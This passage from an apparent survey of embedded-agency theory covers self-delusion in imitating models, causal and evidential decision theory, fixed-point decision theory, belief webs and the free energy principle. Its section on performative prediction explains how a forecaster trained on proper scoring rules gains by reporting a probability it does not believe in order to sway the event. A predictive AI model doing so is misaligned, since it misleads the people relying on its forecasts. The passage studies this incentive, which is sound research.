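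An agent's experience can't correct its forecasts about actions it never takes. If an agent believes, for example, that any departure from its habits would be catastrophic, its habits are optimal given that belief, and it never makes the observation that would change its mind. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn their rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Without further restrictions on beliefs, the concept therefore gives almost no indication of which policies to expect. They also prove the equivalent result for the subjective form of Nash equilibrium, so conventional agents have the same problem.

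Exploration is the remedy, because an agent that sometimes tries each action gets real evidence about all of them. Thompson sampling, described in the last section, is one way to explore, though Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to joint models for future work. Wyeth points out that an agent that reads its own source code would have the problem in an extreme form, because it might become almost certain of everything it will do.

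### What a real system could keep

None of these ideal agents can run on a computer. A program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on choices almost as good as AIXI's, but no program's guesses settle on all of AIXI's exact choices. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that for at least one reflective oracle, a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answers, though nothing indicates when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a reflective version of AIXI has an algorithm that we could stop at any time for an approximate answer, and that it may therefore be easier to approximate than the original.

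A practical agent could use a neural network as its joint model, trained on records of actions and percepts. It could plan a few steps ahead and rely on the network's forecast of the agent's own behaviour after that. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if the network has learned from agents that were predicting each other, it returns its forecast directly, without simulating them, and so avoids an endless chain of "I predict that you predict". Many AI agents share the same underlying model, so an agent could be very likely to meet a near-copy of itself. The paper suggests that such agents might coordinate with little communication.

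The network would lose the guarantee of a grain of truth, because it can represent only a limited range of worlds, and the real one, which includes the network, may not be among them. The theory also doesn't explain how to use limited computing power. Wyeth originally hoped that AIXI could help with this but now doubts it, because an agent with unlimited computation has no reason to use a calculator or make notes.

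## Should an agent treat its own actions as evidence?

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat each of their own actions as evidence about the world. This helps them cooperate with copies of themselves, but in other situations it makes an agent confident without reason. The AI researcher Pedro Ortega argues that an agent should learn only from what happens after it acts, not from the action itself.

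### A model that deludes itself

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Experts know where the prize is and open the correct door 90% of the time. A model learns from many recordings that show which door each expert opened and whether the prize was there, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that experts open each door equally often and find the prize 90% of the time.

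Now the model has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it samples from its prediction of what an expert would do and gets "left". If it adds this choice to the history as though an expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | chose left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The model now assigns a 90% probability to the prize being on the left, although it has learned nothing about where the prize is. If it had sampled "right", it would assign the same probability to the right. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with a similar game, in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog.

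The delusion can make the model lose the prize. Suppose that after choosing, it can pay a fifth of the prize's value to look behind the doors and switch. A model that is 90% sure of its choice expects looking to raise its chance of winning by only 0.1, so it doesn't look and wins half the time. A model that has stayed at 50% pays, always wins, and keeps 0.8 of the prize. Repeated choices can also strengthen the delusion. If the deluded model has to choose again before it sees anything, it repeats "left" with probability 0.82, and a second "left" makes it 98.8% confident.

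The prize's location influenced the experts' choices but not the model's. The remedy is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, which means inferring nothing from it about its usual causes. The probability of the choice then drops out of Bayes' rule, and the model's estimate stays at 50%. If the model could see the prize before choosing, treating its choice as evidence would give the same result as treating it as an intervention, because the choice would add no information. Self-delusion therefore occurs only if the experts knew something relevant that the model can't see.

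To use interventions, the model also has to know what causes what. Suppose a stagehand hears each choice and then puts the prize behind the chosen door 90% of the time. The recordings would look exactly the same, but a model that chose "left" would now be right to expect the prize there with 90% probability. More recordings wouldn't help the model find out which game it is playing.

### Learning only from what happens next

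Ortega and Daniel Braun turned this remedy into a general method, the Bayesian control rule, in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), and *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009). The agent starts with a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis m has a weight w(m), predicts observations, and prescribes the actions that would be right if it were true. If hₖ is the history before step k, the rule is

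w(m | history) ∝ w(m) × Π P(oₖ | m, hₖ, aₖ)

P(next action) = Σ w(m | history) × P(next action | m, history).

Ordinary Bayesian updating would also multiply each weight by P(aₖ | m, hₖ), the probability of the agent's own action under that hypothesis. The rule leaves this factor out, so only observations change the weights. The agent still takes its actions into account, because the probability of each observation depends on what it did. It can choose its actions by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to the weights and doing what that hypothesis prescribes.

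Ortega and Braun derived the rule by imagining a separate agent designed for each possible environment. When past actions are treated as interventions, the rule gives the only single agent with the smallest average KL divergence from all of them.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two ways of updating in a task with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model then imitates this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which machine is best.

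Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times less likely if machine 3 is the best one, so the odds that it is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert would be six times more likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it, also multiplies the odds by six, so they double despite the loss.

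In two of the three runs with this way of updating, the model settled on a machine that was not the best. In one run, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the results.

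The rule doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that keeps to one policy may never see evidence that distinguishes between two hypotheses. Ortega and Braun prove that the agent finds the right behaviour only under extra conditions.

### Getting a neural network to follow the rule

A neural network trained on recordings has no explicit list of hypotheses, so its designers can't just delete a factor. Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training instead. The network predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done, and training makes the network assign that action a higher probability. Because the network chose its past actions without access to the hidden facts, it learns that those actions give no information about them.

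This method needs an expert on hand throughout training. With recordings alone, the network may choose "right" where the recorded expert chose "left", and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with "right" may not help, because the prize may have been in a different place in that game. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relates the problem to a well-known mistake in imitating drivers. A driver brakes for a hazard, braking turns on a light on the dashboard, and the imitator learns to brake whenever the light is on.

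Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested retraining the model on its own games, a remedy that doesn't need an expert. In the door game, the model's choices are unrelated to where the prize is, so the prize is behind the chosen door in half of its games, and an ordinary predictor trained on them correctly predicts 50%. This remedy requires the outcomes to come from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on its own text, without anything to correct it, would only confirm its delusions.

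Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game. The other five were chosen at random each game, and only the experts knew them. The model became far too confident that its own guesses would open the lock. The KL divergence between its forecast and the true probabilities was 1.39 nats, the same as if it were certain of an outcome that had a one-in-four chance. Training the model on its own games made its forecasts more accurate, reducing the divergence to 0.18 nats, but raised its success rate only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that learned from random play instead of experts succeeded 0.05% of the time.

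The study also describes "predictor-policy incoherence", a delusion about the agent's own future. In its example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked to imitate winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. It would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds in the other two rounds, but its first choice is based on how random players finish the game.

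Each time the model retrains on its own wins, it doubles its odds of opening with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games of fixed length that end in a win or a loss, repeating this retraining leads to an optimal policy, as long as the model starts with a nonzero chance of taking each action.

They tried it on noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, counting a draw as half a win. A model trained on every possible game and asked to win scored 0.71 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that incoherence disappears only in the long run, but it leaves open why the model played better.

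### An agent that only imitates

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, extends the control rule to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. As in joint AIXI, the hypotheses are programs weighted by simplicity, but this agent has no reward or planner. It samples its next action from its own forecast, and only observations change the hypotheses' weights.

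Under this rule, the agent can't learn how to behave from its own behaviour. Two programs might predict the same observations but prescribe different actions, and the agent's actions would not count as evidence for either. Ortega solves this with a protocol that works like a worksheet two people fill in together. A coin flip decides whether the world or the agent fills in each blank, and the agent can't tell in advance which it will be. The agent sees the world's answers as observations, so they do change the weights.

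At each blank that the agent fills, its target is the answer the world would have written there. Ortega proves that

expected total of KL(target, agent's forecast) ≤ r × C,

where r is the highest odds that a blank falls to the agent and C is minus the logarithm of the true program's starting weight. For a 1,000-bit program, C is 693 nats. With a fair coin, r is 1, so if every blank has a single correct answer, the agent makes at most 693 mistakes on average over an unlimited lifetime. If it has to fill nine blanks out of ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 6,240.

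The proof has two steps. First, a predictor of this kind has a total loss of at most C on the answers that come from the world. Second, the coin is independent of the answers, so the blanks the agent fills in are a fair sample of the same questions, and its total error on them is at most r times as large.

The guarantee fails if a teacher leaves the agent only the blanks that are hard to fill. It also fails if the agent can tell which blanks it will have to fill, because what it learned from blanks the world filled may then not carry over to its own. This second failure is hard to prevent, since a robot, for example, would usually know when it was its turn to act.

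Ortega says the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. The target is whatever the world would have produced given the visible history, good or bad. In the door game, the target is "left" and "right" equally often. An agent that guesses at random matches it perfectly but wins only half the time, while the experts win 90% of the time.

### When a choice really is evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that an agent inside the world can see its action both as a means and as evidence. Looking at cat pictures, for example, is a way to put off work, but it may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad. Evidential decision theory uses both aspects of an action, while causal decision theory uses only the first. If s is a hidden state and e an outcome, they calculate

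evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s).

The causal and evidential formulas differ only in whether the action changes the probability of the hidden state. Ortega's rule follows the causal formula, and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues follow the evidential one.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, two copies that follow the evidential formula cooperate and get 3 each, while two that follow the causal formula defect and get 1 each.

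Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, even if the predictor is right just 50.1% of the time. A causal agent takes both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the second box adds a thousand dollars either way.

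The causal formula does better in another example. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose that half of all people have the parasite, which costs them 10, and that stroking the kitten is worth 1. If 80% of infected people stroke it and 20% of the others do, the evidential formula gives −7 for stroking and −2 for refusing. The agent refuses, which does nothing to cure it. The table compares average results, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time and the option to look behind the doors:

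| Problem | Link between choice and hidden fact | Choice as evidence | Choice as intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors | Knowledge that only the experts had | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Dilemma against a copy | The same program | 3 | 1 |
| Newcomb's problem | An accurate prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The kitten | A parasite that affects choices | −5 | −4 |

The door example is a poor argument against evidential decision theory. An evidential agent that knew it had chosen at random would also stay at 50%. The deluded model goes wrong because it applies a probability learned from well-informed people to a chooser that knows nothing. In the copies example, the copies run the same program, so the link still holds when the agent chooses. The kitten example is less clear. If the parasite works by creating an urge that the agent can notice, then the agent learns nothing more from its choice once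 it has noticed the urge, and an agent using either formula would stroke the kitten.

The disagreement is therefore about cases where the agent's own choice is linked to a fact but doesn't cause it. Many philosophers think an agent should ignore such links even if it ends up poorer. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% of philosophers favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes and 21% favoured taking one. For someone building an agent, the harder problem is finding out which links still hold when the agent itself chooses, because recordings of other agents don't show this.

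When an evidential agent makes a sequence of decisions, it can treat either its next action or its whole policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues show that these options give different theories, whereas causal decision theory extends to sequences in only one way.

### Models of the environment, the agent and the two together

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models by what they predict. An environment model predicts what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts what the agent would do after any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that actually occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment.

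To compare their sizes, the paper puts two histories in the same state if they lead to the same predictions. In its main example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong, say, 10% of the time. If the agent resets the bit and then keeps leaving it unchanged, and every reading is 1, its belief that the bit is 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.988, then 0.9986, and so on without end. Each belief gives a slightly different forecast of the next reading, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

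The agent in the example follows a simple routine. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more, and then it starts again. Three states are enough to predict its actions. The joint model needs five:

- about to reset;
- about to hold for the first time, with a belief of 0.9;
- about to hold for the first time, with a belief of 0.1;
- about to hold again, with a belief of 0.988;
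- about to hold again, with a belief of 0.5.

The joint model is small because this agent never holds three times in a row. Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to the actions that the agent might take. It has six states, the five above and a single "sink" state for every other action. Any action outside the routine sends the model to the sink, where it stays and makes no predictions. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, but it doesn't determine the full environment model.

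A model fitted to actual behaviour can therefore predict that behaviour perfectly and still contain no information about an action the agent never takes. The recordings of this agent would be the same even if a third hold in a row would destroy the machine. A neural network trained on them has no sink, so it would still produce a forecast for the third hold, which would depend on how the network happens to generalise.

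Such forecasts can mislead a planner even for actions close to familiar ones. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) compares the actions that a learned world model rates highly with what happens when the system carries them out. Some of these actions moved the system further from its goal. The paper concludes that fitting a model to observed outcomes isn't enough, and that training should also teach it to distinguish the consequences of similar actions.

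Exploration fills such a gap only if the agent's reasons for trying an action are unrelated to hidden facts that affect the result. The experts in the door game opened both doors many times, but a player who has to guess still gets the wrong answer from their recordings.

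## Can an action be a belief that makes itself true?

All the theories so far require someone to specify in advance which variables are the agent's actions. Abram Demski has written up a proposal without this requirement, called fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), a name Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant. In FixDT, the agent has only beliefs, and its actions are the beliefs that come true because it holds them. For example, if engineers wire a robot's arm to the robot's probability that the arm will rise, the robot raises the arm by becoming confident that it will rise.

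### Choosing among accurate beliefs

An agent like this can't start from an ordinary prior, because it would be stuck with whatever self-fulfilling beliefs the prior happened to contain. It starts instead with a function b. For any probability p that the agent might give to an event, b(p) is the probability that the event would have if the agent believed p. The agent then follows two rules:

- it may hold only a belief for which b(p) = p, called a fixed point;
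- if there are several fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

An ordinary belief is a special case. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever the agent thinks, b always gives 0.3, so 0.3 is the only fixed point and the agent has nothing to choose.

Now suppose that the arm rises with exactly the probability that the robot believes. Then b(p) = p, and every belief from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. If a raised arm is worth 1 to the robot and a lowered arm 0, its expected utility is p, so it settles on p = 1 and the arm goes up. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a human example in which a man is about to leap over a chasm and his chance of success equals his confidence. Any degree of confidence would be accurate, so he can't choose between them on accuracy alone, but under FixDT he should be certain that he will make it.

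If someone rewires the arm so that it rises with probability 1 − p, the only fixed point is 0.5. The robot's belief affects the arm as strongly as before, but the robot has lost control of it, because any belief other than 0.5 would be false as soon as the robot held it. To find 0.5, the robot has to solve p = 1 − p, because repeatedly correcting its belief to match b(p) doesn't work. A belief of 0.9, for example, would change to 0.1 and then back to 0.9.

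Some wirings have no fixed point. If the arm is certain to rise when p is below 0.5 and otherwise stays down, no value of p is accurate. Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. The sudden drop at 0.5 becomes a very steep slope, and the fixed point lies on it. Demski justifies this requirement by arguing that b represents the agent's own view of how its beliefs affect the world, which can't be perfectly precise.

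FixDT shares with active inference the idea that beliefs directly cause actions, but it keeps utility separate from belief and doesn't allow optimistic beliefs. In the reflex theory, the prediction that moves an arm is false when the brain sends it, whereas FixDT requires a belief to be accurate given that the agent holds it.

### Learning which beliefs have an effect

If engineers have to tell the robot that its arm responds to its beliefs, they are still specifying its list of actions, just in a different place. Demski wants the robot to learn this from experience, but doubts that it always can. The robot sees whether its arm rose, but not what would have happened if it had believed something else.

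Suppose the arm rises with exactly the probability the robot believes, p, but the robot gives 1% weight to a false hypothesis that the arm rises with probability p/2. Averaging the two hypotheses by weight gives 0.99p + 0.01 × p/2 = 0.995p, so the only fixed point is now p = 0. The robot is certain that the arm will stay down, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the robot learns nothing and never moves.

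A motor that always raises the arm when p is above 0.75, and never does otherwise, would prevent this. The same 1% of doubt would only shift the upper fixed point from 1 to 0.995. The robot can still choose that point, and the arm then rises every time. The true hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of 1 and the false one about 0.5, so each trial roughly doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. The upper fixed point still exists if the false hypothesis has less than 40% of the weight.

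Demski explains the difference by distinguishing attractive fixed points from repulsive ones. Near an attractive fixed point, b(p) is closer to it than p is, so events reward the hypotheses that push towards it. Near a repulsive one, b(p) is further away. The two motors below both have fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the table shows what happens if we apply b again and again:

| Motor | Belief | After one step | After two | After three |
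|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening: b(p) = ½ + ½∛(2p − 1) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Blurring: b(p) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)³ | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A robot with the sharpening motor can learn to raise and lower its arm. With the blurring motor, it can reliably learn only a belief of 0.5, although certainty would be just as accurate.

In a comment on FixDT that uses both formulas as examples, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy doesn't think restricting the agent to attractive fixed points is a serious loss. Kosoy sketches an agent that watches two switches, one of which responds to its beliefs while the other is a fair coin. The agent gives each switch a probability of one half of being the one it controls. With the sharpening motor, it can settle on a belief of 0.68 that each switch will be up. The switch it controls is then up 85% of the time and the other 50%. Whenever the controlled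 switch is up and the coin is down, the agent's odds on the right hypothesis rise nearly sixfold. As it becomes surer which switch it controls, its belief about that switch can move close to 0 or 1. With the blurring motor, the agent has only one fixed point, so it has no choice to make.

Kosoy's sketch resolves the learning question for well-behaved motors, but it doesn't help when the best outcome lies at a repulsive fixed point, and the attractive fixed points aren't guaranteed to be good. Demski considers two repairs borrowed from active inference. One is to have the motor shift the agent's probabilities towards success before acting on them, so that good outcomes become attractive. But the motor then needs a definition of success, and if we take this far enough, the motor makes the decisions and the agent is just an ordinary planner.

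The other repair is to bias the beliefs themselves. Demski imagines a television network whose forecasts influence bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers, and the runs increase. The executives could order the reporters to publish numbers 10% below their honest forecasts. But viewers may notice and add the 10% back, and the published numbers would no longer be probabilities that anyone believes.

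### Would a good forecaster report a fixed point?

FixDT simply requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate. Engineers who train a predictor usually try to make it accurate with a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. The quadratic score, for example, is one minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that these rules stop working when the forecast influences the event.

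Suppose a forecast of p gives an event a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected quadratic score is 0.76. If the forecaster reports 1 instead, the event's probability rises to 0.8 and the expected score to 0.80. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting 1, even though it believes the probability is 0.8. If the forecast has half as much influence, making the probability 0.45 + 0.25p, the best report is 0.65 and the true probability is 0.61.

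The forecaster gains points both by being accurate and by making the event easier to predict. An earlier post on the same work, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), compares the forecaster to a trader who already owns many securities that pay out if a candidate wins. The trader may overpay for one more if the purchase improves the candidate's chances, because that makes the securities the trader already owns more valuable.

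No scoring rule removes the problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where a report other than the only fixed point scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the range. For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can build a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a trained model might be careless where the reward is small. With three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the error as small as desired. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the distance between the highest-scoring report and the true distribution averaged 0.10.

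In the paper's own example, a newspaper's forecast affects whether a bank suffers a run, and there are fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 60% point is repulsive and the other two are attractive. What the newspaper prints depends on how it chooses:

| How the newspaper chooses its forecast | Forecast | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| FixDT, preferring no run | 10% | 10% |
| Repeated correction, starting below 60% | 10% | 10% |
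| Repeated correction, starting above 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Highest expected quadratic score | 100% | 95% |

The score-maximising forecaster predicts a run only because, in this example, a run is slightly easier to make predictable than a calm week.

Repeated correction means adjusting each forecast to fit the probability that the last one produced, without considering how the new forecast will change that probability. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that if methods of this kind converge, they converge to a fixed point. A model trained on historical data might learn to forecast this way, because its forecasts couldn't have influenced past events. But if engineers let the model try out forecasts and reinforce those that score well, they bring back the incentive to influence the event. The same can happen if they compare several learning algorithms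 and keep the one with the best total score.

A predictor trained by repeated correction would follow FixDT's rule about accuracy but not its rule about utility. Its prediction would end up at 10% or 90% depending on where it started, regardless of which is better.

### Goals that pull on beliefs

FixDT keeps the agent's goals in a separate utility function, and the agent has to find every fixed point before it can pick the best. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has looked for a theory that needs neither the separate utility function nor the search. In 2025 he proposed coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have their own beliefs and goals and must reach decisions together. Ngo objects that active inference doesn't explain how goals conflict within one agent. A preference prior can give some probability to an evening of work and some to an evening with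 friends, but those numbers settle the trade-off in advance, without describing how the two goals compete or why a person might agree to work and then sabotage the plan.

Ngo's later proposal, belief webs, treats beliefs, goals and actions as one kind of thing. Each belief in the web has to be consistent with its neighbours, but not with everything else that the agent believes. An action is a belief that some actuator makes true, as in FixDT. To explain goals, Ngo uses a runner who starts with these beliefs:

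- she has a 25% chance of training this month;
- if she trains, she has a 36% chance of winning next month's race;
- if she doesn't, she has a 4% chance.

Her overall chance of winning is therefore 12%. Suppose we write her goal into the web in the style of active inference, by fixing her belief in winning at 28%. The web becomes consistent again when her chance of training rises to 75%. That is an improvement, but someone who wants to win should simply train. If we fix the belief in winning at 50%, no chance of training makes the web consistent, because she would have only a 36% chance of winning even if she were certain to train. To make it consistent, she would have to believe something false about how much training helps.

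Ngo's solution is to leave the belief in winning free to change and apply a steady upward force to it, called a drive. The runner's beliefs about how training affects races hardly move, because evidence holds them in place. Her belief that she will train is self-fulfilling, so it can rise to 100%, and her chance of winning settles near 36%. In a perfectly rational agent, the drives would be too weak compared with the evidence to move any beliefs except the self-fulfilling ones.

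This gets the right answer for the runner, but only if she has no strong evidence about her own habits. Ngo thinks that people procrastinate partly because they expect to keep behaving as they have before. If the runner has skipped training every month for ten years, that record also supports her belief that she will skip it again, and a very weak drive won't change that belief. A perfectly rational agent would then be the least able to break a habit. It might avoid this by not treating its own past actions as evidence, much as in Ortega's control rule, but it would then be worse at predicting itself.

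Belief webs are so far an informal sketch. Ngo doesn't know whether a web would find the best equilibrium or get stuck in a poor one near its starting point. FixDT avoids this problem by searching through all the fixed points. It is also unclear how a web should handle beliefs about its own beliefs.

### Definitions of action and goal

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), a post by a mentee of Ngo's, defines these ideas and applies them to language models, including Google's Gemini. It defines an action as a belief that is more likely to be true if the agent holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the agent has learned that whenever it believes this, it does grab the glass. A goal is a belief that the agent considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because the agent's actions don't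 affect it, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the agent thinks it unlikely.

This definition of an action is too broad. It would count hydration as an action if the agent has learned that whenever it believes it will be hydrated, it drinks and becomes hydrated. An appendix to the post narrows the definition to the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that captures everything the agent knows about how its beliefs affect its actuator. Under the narrower definition, grabbing the glass is an action and hydration is only a consequence.

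By the post's own account, its definition of a goal leaves out long-term goals that start out unlikely. A child who dreams of an Olympic medal doesn't expect to win one, so by this definition winning isn't yet a goal, even if the child trains for it every day. The suggested remedy is a built-in bias towards the belief "I will win an Olympic medal", strong enough that beliefs about diet and exercise change to fit it. This bias is close to Ngo's concept of drives. The post doesn't yet include a mathematical version of it.

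The definition also counts side effects as goals. "The glass will be empty" is probable and depends on the agent's drinking, but the agent doesn't drink in order to empty the glass. To separate goals from side effects, we need to know which outcomes the agent would still pursue if it had to reach them by other means. A bias or a drive could supply that information, but then the bias or drive is the goal, and the high probability the agent assigns to the outcome only results from it.

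### Keeping plans separate

In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says he can get out of bed by picturing it happening in a few seconds and letting the picture pass to his muscles. He regards the picture as a plan, although it feels like a prediction and so seems to support these theories. His reason is that the picture serves to control movement, and he can change it without believing anything false about how likely he is to get up. A person can estimate a 40% chance of getting up, based on past mornings, and still use the plan.

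On this view, the brain happens to have evolved to reuse some of its predictive machinery to send control signals, but agents in general need not work this way. Yudkowsky's counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its designers kept prediction and planning entirely separate.

Deep Blue shows that an agent doesn't need to merge prediction and choice. It is less informative about agents that have to predict themselves, because a chess position doesn't depend on what the computer believes about its own next move. One reply to Yudkowsky is that prediction and choice are hard to keep separate in large plans. An architect placing the windows of a house has to predict where the stairs will go, but the architect also decides where the stairs go, and that decision may depend on the windows.

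The man at the chasm is a harder case for a strict separation. He can treat "jump" as an action to plan, but his chance of landing safely still depends on his forecast. If he ignores the benefits of a belief when deciding what to believe, he cannot choose between the many forecasts that would each be accurate if he believed it.

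## Where does the agent end, and must it contain a model?

Every theory so far assumes that we already know which part of the world is the agent. Even FixDT, which needs no list of actions, has to start from some agent's beliefs. Supporters of the free energy principle think the boundary can be found in the statistics of the system itself, and that we can describe what is inside it as holding beliefs about what is outside. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, had already argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

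### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

The free energy principle divides the blanket into sensory and active variables, which gives a loop:

outside → sensory → inside → active → outside

*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the example of a brain, whose blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles. The table shows which variables can directly influence which:

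| Variables | In the brain example | Direct influences on them |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | objects in the world | outside, sensory, active |
| Sensory | receptors | outside, sensory, active |
| Active | muscles | sensory, active, inside |
| Inside | neurons | sensory, active, inside |

This pattern of influences doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. Suppose a woman in a windowless room learns about the weather only from a screen, which shows "hot" or "cold" and is right 80% of the time. Hot and cold weather are equally likely, and the weather hasn't changed since she came in. The screen now shows "hot", which alone would make hot weather 80% likely. But she remembers that the last two readings were "cold", and the three readings together make hot weather only 20% likely. Her memory contains information about the weather that the screen's present state doesn't, so the screen isn't a Markov blanket,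 even though everything she knows about the weather came through it.

### From persistence to belief

The argument for the free energy principle has five steps:

1. The system persists. Random disturbances push it about, but in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each state. Every state therefore has a probability, and so a surprise.
2. We can split the system's motion into a part that goes downhill in surprise, towards typical states, and a part that circulates among states with the same surprise.
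3. The system has a Markov blanket.
4. Each state of the blanket has a most likely inside state and a most likely outside state. If we can work out the second from the first, we can treat the inside state as encoding a belief about the outside.
5. On average, the inside and active variables then move in the direction that lowers variational free energy. The inside seems to update its beliefs about the outside, and the active variables seem to bring the senses into line with those beliefs.

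The conclusion is only that we can describe the system as if it did these things. Such a description may add little, as in step 2. Suppose an animal's temperature drifts back towards 37 degrees at a speed proportional to its distance from 37, with some random variation. In the long run its temperatures form a bell-shaped curve around 37, so surprise is a parabola with its lowest point at 37. The drift moves the temperature down that parabola, but we had to know the drift to calculate the parabola.

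### Which systems meet the conditions?

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) checks Friston's original argument line by line. It finds that his papers define the blanket sometimes by the pattern of influences and sometimes by statistical independence. It uses four-variable systems to show that neither definition implies the other.

Biehl and colleagues also found a mistake in the step from motion to belief. Friston had argued that the KL divergence between the encoded belief and the correct posterior has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum, where the two are equal. But a constant divergence also has zero slope, whatever its value. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that meet the conditions but whose encoded beliefs are as far from the posterior as we like. In other systems, no suitable belief exists.

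Later versions of the principle avoid these counterexamples by assigning the belief to the *most likely* inside state given the blanket's current state, instead of to the actual inside state. But the belief can then be calculated from the blanket alone, so it isn't clear that the inside holds it. Biehl and colleagues add that if the blanket condition is true, the inside can't predict the outside any better than the blanket does. The condition therefore excludes the woman's memory, which is why she knows more than her screen shows.

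Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold in about the simplest systems that could meet them, which have linear equations, random noise and weak links between variables. Exact Markov blankets appeared only for special combinations of link strengths. The argument also requires that no circulating motion connects the four groups of variables, and in these systems that means any two groups must influence each other equally. Together with the pattern in the table, this turns the loop into a chain:

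outside ↔ sensory ↔ active ↔ inside

Biehl and colleagues reached the same chain. The senses can no longer directly influence the inside, and the active variables can no longer directly influence the outside, so their names hardly fit. Living things also tend to have lopsided relations with their surroundings. For instance, light changes what happens in the eye, but the eye has almost no effect on the light.

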